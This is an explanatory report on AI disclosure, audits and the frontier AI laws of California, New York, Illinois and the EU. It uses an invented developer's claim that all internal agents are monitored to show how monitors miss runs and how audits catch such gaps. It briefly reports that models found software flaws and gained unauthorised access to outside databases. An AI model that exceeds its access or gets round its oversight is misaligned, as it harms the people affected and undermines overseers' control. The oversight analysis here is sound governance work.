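# Disclosure, risk reporting and independent assurance in the governance of AI systems

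## What disclosure, risk reporting and assurance are for

Disclosure, risk reporting and independent assurance are ways for people outside an AI company to learn about the dangers of its systems. In disclosure, the developer tells the public, or a narrower group such as its customers, what a system can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. Risk reporting passes information about danger from engineers to managers and the board, and from the company to a regulator, often in confidence. Assurance gives grounds for confidence in a claim because someone has checked it, and it is independent when the checker has no stake in the result. These practices were voluntary for years, but since 2025 the law has begun to require some of them.

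### The information problem

The developer of an advanced AI model trains it, runs the tests, reads the usage logs and decides what to release. Outsiders mostly see the product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. Much of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the developer. If someone uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a real person without consent, the victim suffers the harm, but it does not appear in the developer's accounts. Economists call this an externality, and it weakens the developer's reason to prevent the harm. Competition weakens that reason further, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

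The economist George Akerlof described in 1970 how hidden quality can damage a market, with used cars as his example. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars hold them back and the market fills with bad ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI: a company that spends money on safeguards earns little for it if nobody outside can observe them. The problem extends beyond AI developers. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that most of them publicly acknowledge no AI risks. An investor therefore cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that ignores them, and a company that discloses its risks gets little credit and may attract criticism.

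Older industries show how long such a gap can last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, cites tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The report does not ascribe the same motives to AI companies, many of which have themselves called for transparency. But the comparison requires only that a company have private knowledge of a danger and a commercial interest in how others see it.

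Anyone can buy a cigarette and test it, but outsiders cannot test an AI model that only the developer's staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats this as different in kind from ordinary secrecy, because a regulator cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

### From a claim to a consequence

The worked examples use an invented company, developer D, with invented figures. D has annual revenue of $2 billion. It sells access to one model and keeps a second, stronger one for its staff. Training each model took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This and its revenue make D a "large frontier developer" under US state laws such as California's. D's systems carry out 10 million agent runs a month inside the company. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code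 editor or a web browser, with little human direction.

The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for a US Commerce Department agency, describes accountability as a chain in which disclosure, documentation and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation feeds into liability, regulation and market pressure. A company can make a claim without giving any evidence for it, so it helps to treat the claim and the evidence as separate steps. The chain then has four steps: a company makes a claim, it gives evidence, someone else checks the evidence, and there is a consequence if the claim is false. Disclosure supplies the claim and some of the evidence. Risk reporting supplies evidence too sensitive to publish, and assurance comes from the check. The consequence has to come from elsewhere, from a law, a contract, a court or the company's own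 board.

Suppose D publishes the sentence "all internal agents are monitored".

Without the claim, D may still monitor its agents very well, but nobody can hold it to a commitment. An employee who knows that some runs went unmonitored has no public statement to compare them with. A vague claim is nearly as bad. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the example of a company that says only that it thought about safety before deployment. Verifying that would be easy but nearly useless, so they want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims.

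Without the evidence, the sentence could mean very different things. "Monitored" might mean that D stores logs which nobody reads, that a second model scores every transcript the next morning, or that a monitor can stop an agent in the middle of an action. "All" might leave out runs that researchers start on their own machines. At D's volume, coverage of 99.9 percent would still leave 10,000 runs a month unmonitored. Useful evidence would include a definition of monitoring, a count of runs from the computing records to compare with a count from the monitor's logs, and the results of tests in which staff planted bad behaviour for the monitor to find.

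Without a check, D chooses the evidence, and the team that built the monitor probably reports on its success. D could mislead readers even if it is honest. If D takes its list of runs from the monitoring system, any run that escaped the monitor is also missing from the list, and D will sincerely report full coverage. An outsider who drew a sample from the computing records would have a fair chance of finding the gap. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside scrutiny on both grounds, because developers have incentives to approve their own work and limited ability to see what they have missed.

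Now suppose that the outsider finds 40,000 unmonitored runs, but D faces no consequences for its false claim. The next false claim will have no consequences for D either. Consequences can also come too late to be much of a deterrent. The tobacco settlement of 1998 cost the companies an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, but the link between smoking and lung cancer had been well supported since the 1950s.

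There is some disagreement over which step matters most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that liability rules must correct a company's incentives where outsiders bear much of the harm and know little, because disclosure will not. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* doubts whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because victims struggle to trace a harm to a design choice when information about risk management is not public. Liability therefore depends on disclosure, even though it is meant to make up for disclosure's limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also values audits and certificates as signals because they are hard to fake. If a careless developer can pass an audit as easily as a careful one, buyers still cannot tell the two apart, which is the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market.

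### Why the unit is the system and the company

Whether a model is safe depends on how it is used and what safeguards surround it. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the safety of a knife with the safety of a knife on a playground. D's public model, behind filters and usage limits, may be fairly harmless. The risk changes if D gives the same model write access to D's own code, removes the filters so that researchers can test it, and lets it run overnight. System-level governance means governing an AI system together with its safeguards, its uses and the organisation that runs it.

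Brundage and colleagues call the opposite mistake an abstraction error, meaning a finding that is right about one part but misleading about the whole. They describe four ways to make this error, and D is exposed to all of them.

- An assessor examines the public model, finds it well controlled and takes it to represent the company, while the stronger model works for staff under looser rules.
- D changes a filter threshold or adds a tool after the test, so that the tested configuration no longer exists.
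- Each component passes its own test, but an agent that chains several of them together can do what none of them does alone.
- The product has good security and the storage for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) does not. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without any of D's safeguards.

Their remedy is to examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware is included because a company that cannot account for its own computing power may not know everything it is running. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) takes a similarly broad view of disclosure. It proposes that developers publish information on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of internal models, and of these only capabilities concern the model by itself.

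An assessor can test a model through an ordinary interface in a few weeks, but judging a company takes interviews, internal records and months of work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such broad assessments are hard to do, and they found that third-party assessments at the end of 2025 still concentrated on technical systems, often on models alone. Testing models is still worthwhile, but it is a mistake to treat the result as a judgment of D.

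### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

These terms overlap in ordinary use, and the field has not agreed on definitions. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks and found that even common terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) referred to different actions carried out by different people.

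An evaluation is a test of what a system can do or tends to do. If D plants 500 bad transcripts and its monitor catches 430, the evaluation gives a detection rate of 86 percent, but it does not establish whether that rate is good enough.

An audit is an independent check of claims and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a written conclusion. An auditor of D's claim would ask whether the 500 transcripts resembled real misbehaviour, whether the monitor covered every run, and whether the result met the standard D had set for itself. Goodman reserves the word "audit" for independent work, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also applies it to a company's reviews of itself, so if D announces that it has "completed an audit", it may have done the review itself. An internal audit unit checks a company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks,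 but it is still part of the company.

Certification often follows an audit. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) defines it as formal recognition that a company meets a particular benchmark or standard. A certificate reduces a long document to a single positive result, which saves buyers time but hides any reservations. It can also become outdated, since AI systems change from week to week, and Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

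Assurance is the well-founded confidence a reader should have after a review, and it comes in degrees. A two-week review that relies on D's own documents supports less confidence than a year of access to its records. An audit can also give the reader well-founded confidence that D's claim is false. Financial auditors know that trouble follows when the public misjudges the degree of assurance. Many people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is much more than auditors promise.

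### Who needs to know what

Different people have to decide different things about D, and the same fact about its monitoring reaches them in different forms.

| Audience | What they decide | What they need on D's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | What to repair, and whether to stop an agent | The missed runs and the reason for each, quickly |
| Board | Whether the stronger model stays in use, and what to spend on controls | Coverage, the worst failure, and a view from outside the management line |
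| Regulator | Whether D obeys the law, and whether to step in | Definitions and underlying evidence, if necessary in confidence |
| Customers | Whether to buy, and for which tasks | An independent conclusion about the product they will use |
| Investors and insurers | The price of capital or cover | Figures that they can compare between companies |
| Public | Whether to trust D, and what to ask of lawmakers | A plain account of what D claims, who checked it and what D withheld |

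No single document can serve everyone on this list. An engineer needs a description of the behaviour that D's monitor misses, but that description would also help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give the full audit report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted or summarised version to everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues favour publishing more, arguing that journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. The two positions are compatible if the auditor sees the unredacted text and states publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

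Tomei and colleagues use a formula to show how information is valuable to investors. The risk-adjusted value of an investment is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the outcome may vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. With an expected gain of $10 million, a σ of $8 million and a λ of 0.5, the investment is worth 10 − 4, or $6 million. If a credible audit lets the investor reduce σ to $4 million, the value rises to $8 million, so D has a commercial reason to pay for the audit. But E(X) is the investor's private return, so it excludes harm to strangers unless a law or a court makes D pay for that harm. Tomei and colleagues therefore do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

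### Where the instruments come from

Company accounts are the oldest model for disclosure and assurance. Modern financial auditing grew up in the nineteenth century, when foreign investors were funding American railroads and could not inspect the books themselves. The stock market crash of 1929 led to the first US requirements for public companies to report and submit to audit, and the Securities Exchange Act followed in 1934. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 set up a board to inspect auditors. Another model, the safety case, comes from hazardous industries such as nuclear power. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

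AI developers began with a much lighter form of disclosure, the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in 2019 as a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses and test results. Companies now publish far longer versions, often called system cards. In 2023 leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and in 2024 more companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies kept such promises unevenly. Binding duties followed from 2025 under the European Union's rules for general-purpose models and California's SB 53, which covers incident reporting and safety frameworks (a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks). In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*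 judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect companies' practices or the risks themselves.

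## Finding out which duties apply

A developer's legal duties depend mostly on how much computing power went into its models, how much revenue it has, where it offers the models and what people use them for. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced models, known as frontier models. The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, and federal arrangements are voluntary.

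### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its text, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

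Companies close to either threshold need to check what counts towards it. The computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is below the computing threshold, but another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would bring it to 1.1 × 10^26 and make its owner a frontier developer. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a laboratory that earns almost nothing is still "large" if its controlling parent company has enough revenue.

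The law deals only with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Most of the harm that AI does today, including fake sexual images of real people, falls outside this definition.

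Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in that report, and must also publish and follow a safety framework. Reports of critical safety incidents go privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as do large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Neither is open to requests under the public records law.

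A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement or fails to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't cover other developers, so a start-up with a very large model and $100 million in revenue must publish model reports and report incidents but faces no civil penalty under that clause if it does neither.

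An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators before the final votes, described the bill as "very light-touch" and listed what its sponsors had given up to meet opponents' concerns. They had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The earlier draft also required companies to publish their risk assessments for internally used models, while the final law requires them to send confidential summaries to the state.

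### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original provisions with a text that closely follows California's law, often word for word, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk and the documents that a company must publish are essentially the same as California's. The law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a company based elsewhere can fall under it. It exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

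The largest addition is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the developer's addresses and contacts and, if the developer is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and must pay a share of the office's running costs. It must also send the office its incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and it has less time to report incidents than in California.

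The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The office itself can impose $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees, for a missing or false registration.

New York's office can also make rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, so the state can require more information without passing another law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power, and the legislature there removed a clause that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. According to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026), New York's governor has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office probably could not do this by itself, because the additional requirements mentioned in the Act all concern information.

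The state is still building its capacity to enforce the law. According to Spangler, the office made its first full-time hire in September 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and that the office had opened registration by then.

### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and also uses California's thresholds and definitions. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must register every year with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and most of the other duties start on the same day. The duty to publish a safety framework starts on 1 January 2028. So does a yearly independent audit of the company's compliance, which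 no other state requires and which ends in a published report with redactions.

Incident reports go to both the agency and the Attorney General, and summaries of internal risk go to the agency. The fines match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, with $1,000 a day for registration failures. Failing to commission the audit is also a violation. As in the other two states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

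A company that already complies with the frontier AI laws in California and New York has little more to do for Illinois before 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins. The firm advises companies to use the time to find an auditor, because few candidates are likely to have both safety expertise and audit experience.

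Each of the three laws lets a company meet state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. In California and New York this covers only incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. The federal government might also challenge the state laws. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, noted in July that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law, and thought the audit requirement might make Illinois's law more open to challenge.

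### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places one on the European market, wherever the company is based and whatever its revenue. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore have serious obligations in Europe but none under the three state laws.

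All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation, with some relief for open-source models. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission while the model is still in development, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes in detail how to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. Most of the relevant providers have signed. Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and publish summaries where this helps to manage the risks. Europe therefore relies more on confidential reporting to a regulator, and less on publication, than the American states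 do.

The Code of Practice on the transparency of AI-generated content is a second code with a confusingly similar name. It covers the marking and labelling of AI output, and signing it does not show that a company manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that this code has more than 180 signatories.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company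 even if the breach was only negligent, and can also fine it for failing to hand over documents it has requested.

These powers go well beyond those of any American state, but the AI Office may not have enough people to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

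The Act's other main set of duties covers "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its use than on the size of the model, so even a small program that ranks job applicants qualifies. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. National authorities will do most of the enforcement. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is again €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter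 XII*.

| Regime | Who is covered | What the company publishes | What goes privately to government | Who enforces | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Model reports, safety framework | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
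| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration details | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for registration | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds | Model reports; from 2028 also a safety framework and a redacted audit report | Same as California, plus registration details | Attorney General; emergency management agency for registration | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
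| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Providers on the EU market; strictest duties above 10^25 operations | Summary of training data; under the Code, some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Notification, serious incidents; under the Code, frameworks and model reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; from December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly providers and professional users of systems in listed uses or regulated products | Entry in an EU database for most listed uses | Serious incidents; technical documents on request | Mainly national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

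### Why California chose disclosure

The three state laws deliberately set no level of safety that a model must reach. After the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) described SB 53's provisions as "evidence-generating transparency measures" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. The law was meant to produce the information that later laws would need.

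A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the reasoning at length. It starts from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by dividing the work. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own methods of managing risk. In return, they must disclose the evidence behind those methods, and public bodies check their claims.

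Much depends on how California puts this into practice. Ziosi and co-authors identify three early choices: which companies the law should cover, how much detail a safety framework needs, and how officials should sort incident reports. One author has since moved to Anthropic, which the law regulates, and another to the Office of Emergency Services, which administers the incident reports.

Many people will find this too weak, because a company that writes its own rules can write easy ones. Suppose D's framework promises a test for biological weapons risk every month. If D misses a month, it has broken its framework and may have to pay a fine. A competitor that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" can skip the test without breaking its framework. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether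 and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could publish an assessment that its model is dangerous and still release the model. That would violate SB 53 only if the company's own framework ruled it out, although other laws might apply.

Supporters can reply that nobody in 2025 knew which standards to write. Ziosi and co-authors recount that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that had previously been hypothetical. A detailed standard from 2025 might well have focused on the wrong tests. Disclosure also has some force of its own, because once D has published a framework, the Attorney General can hold D to it and anyone can compare it with a competitor's. Even so, the Carnegie paper says that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter", and that California still needs better capacity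 for evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

The reply is convincing as a defence of a first law, but it depends on someone verifying companies' claims, and the provisions for this are limited. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to receive and review reports. It does not expressly empower the office to inspect a company, demand its records or test a model, which an official would need to do to check a claim such as D's about its monitoring. The evidence will also reach lawmakers slowly. California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by the start of 2029, and all of them will anonymise and aggregate the incidents. Illinois has dealt with part of the problem by requiring audits. In California, the objection will become harder to answer each year that the disclosures lead to no standards.

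### Voluntary commitments and federal bills

At the federal level, companies have made promises that no statute backs. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains four commitments, and in December its six signatories set dates for meeting them. They are to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The first date comes a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins, so the accord could produce the first regular outside audits of American frontier developers.

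The accord leaves the most important terms undefined. It does not specify who may audit, so a signatory could choose an accounting firm with no knowledge of AI or a small research group that has never audited anything. It does not define independence, so an auditor that also sells consulting services to the company or holds its shares might qualify. It also does not specify whether the company must publish a bad finding, tell the government, fix the problem or stop using the model. The Illinois law at least bars financial ties between the auditor and the company, requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence and makes the company publish the result.

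A voluntary promise can have some legal consequences. If a signatory announces that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls on catastrophic risk, and this is untrue, the announcement may break the state laws against false statements. A company that misses the deadline and claims nothing would not break those laws by doing so.

The federal government has also begun to review models before release. Latham & Watkins describe the voluntary process, which an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up. The government has not published the framework for the reviews, so a developer cannot know in advance what reviewers will test or what a poor result would mean, and the public cannot judge how much a completed review is worth. It is also hard to see how Illinois could accept an unpublished framework as a substitute for its own rules, since the state would have to show that the two were substantially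 equivalent.

Congress may eventually replace some of this with law. Three major proposals were under discussion in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. None has passed, so D has no duties under them.

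### Which duties D has

Suppose D is based in California and sells its public model throughout the United States and Europe. It is a large frontier developer, so California's law has applied to it in full since January 2026. It must register in New York and Illinois by 1 January 2027 because customers use its model there. By the start of 2028 it must have a framework that satisfies Illinois law, and its first Illinois audit is due that year.

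In the three states, a company must publish a model report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. D's staff are not a third party, so D does not have to publish a report on its most capable model, which it has not released. D's safety framework must still cover that model, and D must send the states summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using it.

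In Europe the public model counts as a model with systemic risk. The internal model may count too, depending on how D uses it. According to a recital in the AI Act, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the internal model only helps D's researchers to summarise papers, the duties probably do not apply to it. If it writes and maintains the code on which D's public service runs, D would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

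D has no high-risk duties as long as it sells only general access to a model. From December 2027, a customer that builds a recruitment tool on the model and sells it in Europe will normally be the provider of a high-risk system. D would take on the high-risk duties itself if it launched such a tool under its own name.

The fines differ enormously in relation to D's revenue of $2 billion a year.

| Maximum fine | Amount for D | Share of annual revenue | Time in which D earns it |
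|---|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | 0.05% | About 4 hours |
| New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.05% | About 4 hours |
| New York or Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.15% | About 13 hours |
| New York or Illinois, a full year without registration | $365,000, plus unpaid fees | 0.02% | Under 2 hours |
| EU, general-purpose models | $60 million | 3% | About 11 days |

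D would need to commit 21 violations in New York, each fined at the maximum, for its fines there to exceed the European figure. The state laws do not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear how quickly a company could reach 21. If D breaks its framework by leaving 40,000 agent runs unmonitored, a court might treat this as one violation or as many.

The size of the possible fine changes D's incentives. Suppose proper monitoring would cost D $5 million a year. If D skips it and pays a single $1 million fine, it is $4 million better off, even if it was certain to be caught. With a possible fine of $60 million, skipping the monitoring costs more on average than doing it once the chance of the full fine exceeds 1 in 12. This calculation leaves out lost customers, lawsuits and the Commission's power to order changes, any of which could cost D more than the fine. It also assumes D would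 receive the maximum penalty, though all of these laws allow lower ones.

D's claim that "all internal agents are monitored" shows that even the small fines are uncertain. The claim is wrong for 40,000 of 10 million runs, or 0.4 percent, and the state laws prohibit only statements that are materially false or misleading. They also exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. D honestly believed its figures, so the dispute would be over whether it was reasonable never to check them against the computing records. If D lost in all three states, it could owe $3 million. But an Attorney General would first have to learn of the gap, and until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, would most likely learn of it from one of D's employees.

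## Publishing safety frameworks and model reports

A large frontier developer has two main documents to publish. The safety framework sets out company-wide rules for finding and limiting severe risks. The model report describes what happened when the company applied those rules to one model. By reading both, an outsider can compare what the developer promised with what it reports having done.

### What goes into a safety framework

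California's law lists ten subjects, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces item by item. A large frontier developer must describe its approach to each of them:

1. following national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
3. choosing safeguards in the light of those tests
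4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. bringing in third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that the company follows its own procedures
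10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight

Since the company supplies the answers, D could probably satisfy the fifth item by writing that it hires outside assessors only when its own staff lack the expertise.

The EU Code of Practice requires companies to explain more of their reasoning. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company that signs to divide each main risk into tiers, explain which level of risk it accepts and describe the safeguards each tier would need. The company must name "trigger points" in a model's development, such as a certain amount of training or wider access for staff, at which it will run quick extra tests. It must also say who is responsible for which risks, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead.

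The Code also requires a forecast. If D's most capable model is in the second tier for cyberattacks, D must estimate when it will have a model in the third tier and state its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates. The forecast may be the most useful item in either list, because it gives the regulator advance notice and lets anyone who has it check later how well D understood its own progress.

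### What goes into a model report

In California, every frontier developer must publish seven pieces of information with a new model: the company's website, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This would all fit on one page, and little of it concerns danger. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It may include all this in a longer system card. The law sets no minimum length for the summaries, so a developer could summarize a year of testing in one paragraph.

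The European report goes to the AI Office and is much more detailed. The company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must describe how it ran and scored each relevant test, how the risk differs with and without safeguards, and what the safeguards cannot do. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must attach any available reports by outside evaluators, or explain why it used none.

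The company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Suppose the company reports that its model scored 10 percent on a test of dangerous biology. That score would be reassuring if the model could not answer the questions, but less so if it refused to, because someone might find a way around the refusals. The samples would probably show whether the model was unable to answer or was refusing.

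Under the Code's transparency chapter, customers who build products on a model can ask its developer for technical documentation and should receive it within 14 days (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). The developer must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years but need not publish them.

The two regimes also differ in how long a document may stand before the company has to revise it.

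| Document | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review at least once a year | Approve at least two weeks before release; review every 12 months, or sooner if necessary |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approval, with a log of changes |
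| First model report | Publish before or at release | Give to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Later model reports | Only for a substantially modified model | When the safety justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and in April a researcher finds a way to switch off its safeguards. California does not require a new report, because the model has not changed. The Code requires the developer to update its existing report if the discovery seriously undermines the developer's reasons for thinking the model is safe.

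### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 bans any frontier developer from misleading people in a material way about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could apply to a blog post, an interview or a presentation to investors, because the text in AGORA does not limit it to the documents that the law requires. A company that broke a voluntary safety promise used to risk mainly bad publicity, but a large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a fine under the penalty clause (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025).

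According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exemption during the bill's passage. It covers only statements, not a company's failure to do what its framework promises.

D's defence therefore depends on where it writes that "all internal agents are monitored". If the sentence appears only in a blog post, D can argue that it honestly and reasonably believed it. If D promises in its framework to monitor every agent, the 40,000 unmonitored runs violate the framework whatever D believed. Its honesty might still reduce the fine, which depends on how severe the violation is.

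To limit this risk, D's lawyers will probably prefer "appropriate monitoring" to any number. They may also advise staff not to discuss catastrophic risk in public. D's framework must still address all ten subjects, but SB 53 does not reward a company for being specific.

### Turning a vague sentence into a testable one

Suppose D's draft framework contains the sentence "we monitor our systems carefully". No discovery about D's systems could clearly prove this false. A version that an outsider could test would need a threshold, a measure and a date:

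> From 1 March 2027, an automated monitor will score the full transcript of at least 99.9 percent of internal agent runs within 24 hours after each run ends. Every month we will compare the monitor's logs with the computing cluster's own job list and publish the resulting figure within 15 days.

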